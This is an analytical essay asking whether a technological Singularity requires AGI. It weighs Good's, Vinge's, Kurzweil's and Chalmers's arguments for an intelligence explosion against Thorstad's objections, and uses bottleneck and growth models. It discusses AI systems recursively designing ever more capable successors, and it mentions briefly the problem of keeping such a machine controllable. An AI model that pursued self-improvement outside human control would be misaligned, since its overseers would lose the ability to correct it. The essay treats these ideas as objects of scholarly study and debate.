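# Does the Singularity depend on artificial general intelligence, and how far away is AGI given what is known about the brain?

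## What do people mean by the Singularity and by AGI?

The technological Singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast and so deep that nobody living before it can foresee life after it. In a narrower sense, the word means an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each generation of machines designs a better one. The best-known predictions place the Singularity before the middle of this century, and artificial intelligence plays a large part in all of them. The kind of AI in question is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do.

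Doubters argue that the Singularity can't be near because no machine will match the human mind until science understands the human brain, and neuroscience is far from doing so. This argument is much stronger under some meanings of "Singularity", "AGI" and "understanding the brain" than under others.

### Three ideas under one name

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes this recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarks that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind. Vinge instead used the term to mean the creation of minds greater than human ones, a sense he had introduced in a 1983 opinion article, according to the philosopher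 David Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*.

By 2007 people were using the term "Singularity" so loosely that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste" in an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He sorted views of the Singularity into three schools and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

He called one school accelerating change and gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil as its leading advocate. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so anyone who expects the next few decades to bring as much change as the last few will guess too low. The strong claim adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which would let forecasters predict when a given technology will arrive. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil calls the mechanism the law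 of accelerating returns, by which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. His main evidence is the price of computing. He estimates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote that book as it had in 2005.

Vinge's school is called the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over that work, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong claim is that the future after that point is completely unpredictable, because nobody can work out what a mind better than their own will do. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it does.

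The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and Yudkowsky calls himself an advocate of it. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop is like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process continues to superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

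Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the observation that transistors keep shrinking, so that computers keep getting more powerful) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099 is assuming that the new minds will be predictable, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. They are also assuming that these minds won't speed up the trend, which contradicts the strong claim about an explosion.

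The schools work better for sorting arguments than for sorting people. Vinge's essay contains acceleration and a runaway as well as a horizon. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, also uses Vinge's image, comparing the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past. He denies that anything becomes infinite there, and he thinks people can say sensible things about the far side. Chalmers takes Good's explosion as the core sense of the word. He sets aside a looser sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences) and a very strict one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

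These definitions bear on the doubters' reply. An intelligence explosion needs some kind of greater intelligence to start, though Vinge allowed for routes to it other than AI. Accelerating change, at least in its core form, is defined without reference to machine minds.

### The dated predictions

| Author | Made in | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", leading to an intelligence explosion | By 2000 (more likely than not) |
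| Vinge | 1993 | Intelligence greater than human, by any route | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 1999, kept in 2024 | Human-level AI, able to pass a demanding Turing test | By 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005, kept in 2024 | The Singularity, in which people merge with AI | About 2045 |

Good thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would be built in the twentieth century. It wasn't, but because he gave only a probability, this one failure doesn't refute his reasoning. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has about four years left.

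These predictions are about different events. Good and Vinge predicted when something smarter than any human would arrive. Kurzweil's 2029 date is for a machine that can pass as human in a text conversation, a test Alan Turing described in 1950, under stricter rules than usual that Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor set for a bet. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he equated that milestone with AGI, said it would probably come before 2029, and kept 2045 for the Singularity. He puts the Singularity sixteen years later because his version requires much more than AGI. He expects nanotechnology to connect the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud, and people to extend their minds many millions of times over. A reader could accept his AGI date and still find his Singularity prediction far-fetched, or the reverse if brain-computer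 interfaces turned out to be easier to build than AGI.

Other forecasters of the period gave similar dates. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century, based partly on estimates of the brain's processing power. Yudkowsky predicted a Singularity by 2021 in a 1996 essay that he later marked as obsolete. Chalmers was more cautious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

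### How good is "general"?

People who use the term AGI roughly agree on what it means, but it is harder to decide whether a particular machine qualifies. Kurzweil told Science Friday that it means a computer that can basically do anything a human can do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists that phrase among rival definitions and rejects it, partly because it leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

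Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), a team of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, give a lenient answer in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. They hold that AGI already exists "by reasonable standards", as quoted by the philosophy site Daily Nous. They reject any single decisive test and weigh evidence in tiers, much as people judge one another. Erika Johnson describes the tiers in a piece for the University of California. The lowest, which the team calls Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen, Belkin and colleagues judge that the leading language models meet the first two tiers,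 and they don't require the third because few humans ever reach it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a demanding definition. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tries to measure this with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on novel problems, working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories. These abilities are drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the overall score, and only 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

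GPT-5's scores on individual abilities are more informative than its 57% total. The model got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for novel reasoning, and zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from recent experience and retain what is learned. GPT-4 also got zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". Stronger models have come out since, so 57% shouldn't be taken as a measure of the best systems of late 2026. The total also depends on the choice to give every ability the same 10% weight, which rewards breadth. Someone who cared mainly about scientific research would be unlikely to weight reaction speed as heavily as reasoning.

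The two publications appeared only four months apart, so progress in that time seems unlikely to explain much of their disagreement. Chen and colleagues treat many qualities of human thought as inessential to general intelligence, so a machine that is excellent in many areas can still qualify despite a gap in one, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat any gap as disqualifying. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definition, likewise finds that the systems of 2025 fail the psychometric definition because it requires parity across the whole profile of abilities. It also finds that this definition doesn't make clear whether a machine may wait for a person to prompt it.

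Public announcements have mostly skipped this step. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Hassabis told an interviewer in 2026 that AGI was still two or three years off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post about a new model from Anthropic, is more careful. It defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. The post acknowledges that this standard excludes most actual jobs, and it still concludes that the model only "almost" meets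 it.

A machine that does nearly all the cognitive work people do is closer to the demanding end of this range. Such a machine wouldn't need a perfect score on every test, but it would probably need to be able to keep learning, since so much human work depends on that.

AGI also differs from superintelligence, a system far beyond the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers's scale uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which by definition far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, belongs at the upper end. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a scale based on percentiles of human performance. On that scale, an "expert" AGI performs at the 90th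 percentile across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a superintelligent AI outperforms all humans.

So Chen and colleagues could be entirely right even if no Singularity has begun. Showing that AGI would lead to superintelligence takes a further argument, which people can doubt while accepting the claim about AGI.

### Some facts about the brain

The brain processes information mainly through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses to one another. One neuron affects the next at a synapse, a junction where a pulse in the first cell makes a pulse in the second more or less likely. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of these changes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a typical neuron has thousands of synapses, for a total of a hundred trillion or more. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly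 the power of a dim light bulb.

People often quote that last figure because it shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible in a small, cool object that uses very little power, but it doesn't show how to build another one.

"Understanding the brain" can mean at least three things. Suppose a woman looks up a telephone number and remembers it while she dials. A neuroscientist might know which neurons in her brain connect to which, and through which synapses. A map of this wiring, for all or part of a brain, is called a connectome. The neuroscientist might instead know how the activity unfolds: which cells fire while she reads the number, which keep firing until she has dialled, and how each pulse leads to the next. Or the neuroscientist might know what the brain computes and how it learns, and so be able to state the method those cells use to hold seven digits in order and the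 rule by which synapses change if she learns the number by heart.

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. We could have a complete wiring diagram of a brain and still be unable to explain how that brain remembers anything. Different projects also need different kinds of knowledge. Whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would, requires very detailed knowledge of the wiring and the activity, but it might succeed even if the people running it never understood the brain's methods. An engineer who wanted to use those methods in a new machine would need to know the computation and the learning rules, and could ignore nearly all of the wiring.

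### The sceptical argument

Doubters who say AGI depends on understanding the brain take some of their support from believers in the Singularity. Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would first have to learn more about "the human brain or human thought or both". Kurzweil predicted in 2006 that researchers would work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, or by about now, and used this to argue that the software for human-level intelligence would be ready in time. Neither went quite as far as the doubters do. Good's wording allows that studying thought alone might be enough, and Kurzweil described the brain as one of several sources of algorithms.

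Others, most prominently Paul Allen and Mark Greaves in a 2011 exchange with Kurzweil, used the link between AGI and brain science to argue against the forecast. They argued that if the forecast depends on neuroscience, and neuroscience is slow, the forecast is wrong. Chalmers had already reported his impression that most neuroscientists found such dates too optimistic, although he cited no survey.

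Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The predictions of a Singularity need AGI.
2. AGI needs an understanding of the brain.
3. That understanding is far off.
4. Therefore the Singularity is far off.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and the words keep the same meanings throughout. "Understanding" is the word most likely to change meaning. Someone could defend premise 2 because engineers need some idea of how learning works, and premise 3 because nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain. Both remarks could be correct, but together they wouldn't support the conclusion, because they use "understanding" in different senses. The meaning of "AGI" can change too. If the lenient definition is right, AGI arrived while the brain was still largely a mystery, so premise 2 is false. Under the demanding definition, premise 2 remains an open question.

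## Does the argument for a Singularity need AGI as a premise?

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that AGI is necessary for a Singularity. Believers have mostly defended a different claim, that AGI, or a machine somewhat better than that, would be sufficient to bring one about. Neither claim implies the other. Someone could accept the whole case for an intelligence explosion and still think that one could start without AGI, or could think AGI necessary but doubt that it would be enough to start one.

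### Good's argument

Good's ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than people at every intellectual activity. That includes designing machines, so it would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

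This argument is about what would be sufficient for a Singularity, and it starts with a machine well above AGI. A machine that only equals people has no obvious advantage over the people who built it. Good addressed the step from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence in a single sentence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can already make new brains by having children. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He didn't explain why double would be enough.

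If the extra money only buys speed, it may not be. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from a strong kind that thinks in ways people can't, and he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. (A human-level mind is a better starting point than a dog, since people do make discoveries when they have enough time.)

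### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers set out the argument in steps so that critics would have to say which one they reject. In his terms, AI is human-level, AI+ is above any human, and AI++ is superintelligence. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long. The extension premise is that if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, and the amplification premise is that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. He allowed centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", so his conclusion is far less bold than Kurzweil's. He also attached to each premise the proviso that war, lack of resources, disinclination or deliberate prevention might stop intelligent systems from building what they can build.

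His main support for the equivalence premise is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate. For the extension premise, he also needed an "extendible method", which is a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Sexual reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it doesn't look extendible, because improving how people have sex doesn't make their children more intelligent.

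Copying a brain may have the same defect. If engineers build a rough emulation of a physicist's brain and then refine it, the best they can get from refinement alone is the same physicist on a computer. To surpass her, they would have to run the emulation faster, run many copies together, alter it, or study it until they understood how it thinks. Chalmers expects some of these to work, so he still counts emulation as a help towards AI+. But altering the emulation intelligently, or learning from it how thinking works, would take much of the understanding that the engineers had avoided needing by copying.

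The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the premise only requires a method that can be extended from human level to slightly above it. He expects the more intelligent systems that result to find new methods.

The amplification premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed ratio, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence.

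### An explosion that starts from something narrower

This argument assumes that "intelligence" is a single thing that can be measured and compared between people and machines. Many researchers doubt that, so Chalmers restated the argument without that assumption, using two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that people can build systems with more of it than they have, and systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again. H is something people care about, such as the ability to do science. A large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H, so if G explodes, H rises too.

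His example of G is programming ability. Suppose each generation of programs is 10% better at programming than the last, and that science becomes a hundred times more capable once programming ability has risen a thousandfold. The thousandfold rise takes 73 generations, a figure calculated without any assumption about intelligence.

The restatement matters for the sceptical argument because programming ability is much narrower than AGI. A machine with the jagged profile that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, with excellent mathematics and no lasting memory, might still be good enough at AI research to build a successor that has one. Chalmers allows for this, since G only has to correlate with the capacity to *create* systems with H. He also points out that the loop could in principle begin with a system far below human level, if that system could improve itself. He didn't claim to know of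 such a system, and the examples he mentions, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", were still only theoretical when he wrote.

So an intelligence explosion need not start with AGI. Any explosion that ends in a superintelligent machine still passes through AGI or goes straight past it, because a machine far better than people at nearly every intellectual task can also do what people do. The sceptic is right that machine superintelligence is impossible without AGI. But it doesn't follow that people must first work out how to build AGI themselves, and the rest of the sceptical argument depends on that.

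AI research may be so varied that only a general machine could do it. Choosing which problem to work on, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong and persuading colleagues to change course aren't obviously programming tasks. If they are essential to AI research, G is close to general intelligence.

### Vinge's other routes

An intelligence explosion might also start with people. Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence, and only one was a computer that "wakes up" by itself. A large network might also wake up together with its users, an interface between person and computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. Here the term also covers drugs and genetics.

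He thought amplification was a much easier route than AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved." Improving a mind that already works ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then building one. He said that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time. He didn't think the Singularity had already happened in 1993, so he must have thought it would take far more amplification than that.

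**Networks.** Vinge thought the Internet was moving faster than anything else on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else." It has grown enormously since, but people and networks alone have not produced runaway progress. It is hard to say when a group of connected people becomes a superhuman mind. If it only has to know and do more than any individual, the scientific community has been one for centuries, and it has sped up progress without causing an explosion. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge kept networks on the list but said their human side is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. If most of the growth comes from the machines, this route starts to look like AI with human participants.

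In 1993 Vinge distinguished between slow and fast connections to the brain. A link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and it might not have to reach precisely chosen neurons, since the brain is good at learning to use whatever connection it gets. Tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. He expected the problem to be vastly harder if the fast link had to be in addition to the brain's existing pathways.

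Researchers have since given paralysed people implants that turn brain activity into speech. These implants restore an ability that most people already have, and they mainly carry signals out of the brain. They don't make their users reason better, which an implant would have to do to lead to a Singularity.

People could also try to raise intelligence through genetics, for example by creating several embryos through in vitro fertilisation and implanting the one whose genes predict the highest test scores. The length of a human generation severely limits this approach, whatever the size of the gain. If selection raised the average by a hypothetical ten IQ points per generation, three or four generations would add 30 to 40 points in a century. That is roughly the pace of the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade during the twentieth century, which didn't set off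 an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers made a similar calculation when the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the Flynn effect and cultural progress would lead to superintelligence without AI. Three IQ points per decade gives 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but the gain is far smaller than the difference between a human and a mouse.

The delay matters even more for anyone who expects the process to speed up. A selected embryo has to be born, grow up and learn biology before it can help to select the next generation better, and greater intelligence won't shorten childhood much. A child conceived now will be about three when Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030. Drugs and surgery could act on adults, so they avoid this delay. But Chalmers doubts that any enhancement built around a biological core could go very far, because biological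 processing is slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits. He expects such enhancement to be at best a first stage, after which people either replace the core or design something new.

Vinge seems to have moved in the same direction. In 2010 he kept his predicted dates for the Singularity, but his list from that year has no separate entry for biology. It adds "Digital Gaia", a world in which sensors and processors are embedded in nearly every object, and includes the remark that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs."

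### Do these routes depend more on neuroscience?

Dropping AGI from the argument for a Singularity may avoid the brain objection, but that depends on the route, because the human routes need very different amounts of brain science.

A high-speed brain interface probably requires more knowledge of the brain than AI does. An AI engineer can try designs that have nothing to do with the brain, but someone who wants to feed useful information into a particular brain has to work with the way that brain represents information. Vinge concedes this in his account of the optic nerve. He suggested getting around the problem by having electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was still developing, so that the brain would form connections with them. He proposed trying this in animals and didn't expect any intelligence amplification in the first years.

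Embryo selection needs very little neuroscience. Breeders improved cattle for centuries without knowing what a gene was, and people could similarly select embryos using a statistical link between genes and test scores, without knowing how those genes affect the brain. Networks of people need no neuroscience, because people can talk to each other without knowing how their brains do it.

Dropping AGI as a premise therefore strengthens the brain objection against brain-computer interfaces, the route closest to Kurzweil's hope of connecting the brain to the cloud. Selection and networks avoid the objection, but selection is far too slow to meet any of the well-known dates predicted for the Singularity, and there is little sign that networks will produce runaway progress unless their machines become much more capable.

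### Would AGI be enough?

The simplest reason to expect an explosion after AGI arrives is speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made a version of this argument in 1985, and Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's summary of it. In this version, computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once human-level machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so speed would pass every finite level within that time. This argument starts from AGI and doesn't require the machines to become more intelligent, but physical limits would stop the series at some point.

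*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general condition for a singularity in this strict, mathematical sense. The times between generations must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity. In one of its examples, each step adds an enormous amount, but the steps don't shorten fast enough for a singularity. In another, the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, while the time per generation shrinks slightly faster, and a singularity does occur. Embryo selection fails the first condition because human generations hardly shorten.

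Self-improvement can also fall short of superintelligence if the gains shrink too fast. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a system whose every improvement is half the size of the one before. It can improve itself forever without exceeding double its original intelligence. Chalmers worried about a similar sequence, in which a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21%.

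The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks we should expect shrinking gains. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, so his case doesn't depend on how well we understand the brain. He disputes the strong claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim needs very good evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied.

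He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Research productivity in chip making fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chip makers kept Moore's law going only by increasing research spending enough to make up for it. More intelligent researchers would do better, but he thinks research gets harder because the remaining discoveries are harder to make.

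Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Chip factories take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also warns against extrapolating growth indefinitely. A well-known 1960 model projected that world population would reach infinity in 2026, but growth slowed, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion around 2100.

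His last argument is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing led to only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The evidence from the games, at least, seems weaker than it looks, because chess ratings use a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had noted that, in general, an argument about the growth of intelligence can succeed on one measure and fail when that measure is rescaled.

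Thorstad's criticism of the proportionality thesis is harder to answer. Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis was that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, while the difference between what they could design (a computer, or nothing of importance) is huge. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the relation would hold over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability.

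Chalmers acknowledged this weakness in his reply to critics. He wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make an explosion credible. Defenders have to show that designing AI differs from teaching, perhaps because AI designers can replace the hardware, while teachers always work with the same human brain.

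Chalmers's fallback argument is that even if intelligence levels off, faster and more numerous minds might still produce most of a Singularity's effects. He imagines a single being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project, with its hundreds of geniuses, did in five years. He thinks such a being would be close to superintelligent.

Later defenders have similarly retreated to weaker claims. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post introducing a paper that its author wrote with Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. The paper claims that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. It also offers a mathematical model and some evidence for strong growth. According to *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable,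 but self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do.

Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because the number and quality of AI researchers would grow as the problems got harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which an explosion happens only if the returns to research exceed a threshold.

The argument depends partly on what happens when a company copies an AI researcher. In the comments on the forum post, its author imagines duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading lab. Many Avas would probably outperform the same number of new recruits, since a lab that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. A commenter replies that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science depends on people who disagree. Both points seem right, and which matters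 more probably depends on whether the copies can be trained to differ.

On this evidence, AGI isn't clearly sufficient for an intelligence explosion in the strong sense. Thorstad argues that defenders of an explosion haven't justified much confidence in it, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it's impossible. His objections have much less force against the weak version.

### Which predictions need AGI?

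| Prediction | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | AGI | He treats this milestone as AGI |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine and then an explosion | AGI, at least as a stage | The machine can do everything people can do, and more |
| Solomonoff: a speed explosion | AGI, as the starting point | Human-level machines have to take over the design work |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity in about 2045 | AGI, as he describes it | People extend their minds by merging with AI |
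| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030 | Some superhuman intelligence | Enhanced people or networks would count |
| Accelerating change, in its core form | Neither | It concerns the pace of technology, whoever produces it |

The sceptic's first premise is therefore true of most of the dated predictions. It is false of Vinge's prediction as he worded it, but that helps a believer little because the routes that avoid AI look unlikely to succeed by 2030. Accelerating change is the clear exception, and showing that AGI is far off would not affect its core claim.

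Vinge wouldn't have called that a Singularity, because he thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of one. Without it, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He imagined that hardware would become very powerful but then stop improving, because designing the next generation would be too complex for people and no machine could take over. He thought this would probably look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

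## Could technology and the economy speed up sharply without AGI?

A machine can affect the economy without being general. A combine harvester can only harvest crops, but it replaces dozens of farm workers. Whether specialised machines could together make technology speed up sharply depends on how much work they leave to people and how easily the economy can do without that work.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

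Suppose researchers spend 90 days of a 100-day laboratory project on design and data analysis, and the other 10 waiting for cells to grow. If software then does the 90 days' work a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.9 days. The cells still take 10, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about nine times faster. Growing the cells is now the bottleneck, a task that nobody can yet automate and that limits the speed of the whole project.

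In general, if machines do a share f of the work s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work automated (f) | Speed-up if machines are 100 times faster | Speed-up if machines are infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

Automating the last few per cent of research would speed it up far more than automating the first half. But machines could fall well short of AGI and still make research about nine times faster. They could do this by doing nine tenths of the work a hundred times faster and leaving the hardest tenth to people, which would fit ninety years of progress into ten.

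The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that every project needs the same amount of each, and that people can start the remaining work as soon as the machines finish. If the researchers already did their analysis while the cells grew, faster analysis saves less time. If the remaining step belongs to a different team that has no spare time, the work waits. But a laboratory with cheap, excellent simulations might redesign the project so that it needs fewer cells.

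Economists describe this last possibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one can't replace another. Economists call such tasks "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much total output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share f of costs, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

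(1 / (1 − f)) ^ (σ / (1 − σ))

At σ = ½ the exponent is 1, and the result matches the last column of the table. Automating 90% of the work multiplies output by 2.7 if σ is 0.3, by 10 if it is 0.5, and by 1,000 if it is 0.75. At σ = 1, output has no limit, however small the automated share. So a small change in the assumed ease of substitution can affect output more than a large change in what the machines can do.

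Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3, which makes the gains look small. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 2%. They then suppose that machines take over all the work someone could do remotely with a computer, which they treat as a third of the economy. Output rises by only 18%, because the other two thirds still limit it. (At σ = 0.75 it would more than triple.)

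A machine that could do all remote work would be close to AGI, so by this calculation even AGI needn't produce a boom. But the calculation is incomplete because it holds everything else fixed, including technology. Such a machine would presumably also invent things, such as robots to do the remaining two thirds of work.

### When research feeds on its own results

To include invention, economists use a model in which the growth of technology depends on its present level and on research effort. In the notation of Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, with the constant written out, it is

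g = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

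If people do all the research, each advance lowers technology's growth rate, g, unless research effort rises. Technology can grow steadily only at λ/φ times the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the US economy, which means that research effort has to grow by about 3% for technology to grow by 1%. This estimate quantifies the fishing-pond problem that Thorstad raises against an intelligence explosion.

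Now suppose that AI supplies the effort, and that each 1% improvement in technology makes that AI supply θ% more effective effort. R is then proportional to A^θ, and with c adjusted to absorb the proportion, the equation becomes

g = c × A^(λθ − φ)

If λθ is less than φ, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and growth slows toward zero. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If λθ is greater than φ, every advance raises the growth rate, and technology would reach infinity in a finite time if no physical limit stopped it. This runaway condition can also be written as (λ/φ) × θ > 1.

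The condition doesn't determine how fast the runaway would be. In this model the time to infinity is 1 / ((λθ − φ) × g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 4% a year and λθ exceeds φ by 1, the model reaches infinity in 25 years. If λθ exceeds φ by only 0.1, it takes 250 years, and for most of that time few people would notice anything unusual.

The model also covers the case where AI does only part of the research. If AI's contribution has a weight a between 0 and 1, human effort has the remaining weight, and the amount of human effort is fixed, the condition for runaway growth becomes λθa > φ. With λ and θ both at 1 and φ at ½, AI's weight needs to be only a little more than half. Growth could then run away while people were still doing essential work, without anyone having built AGI.

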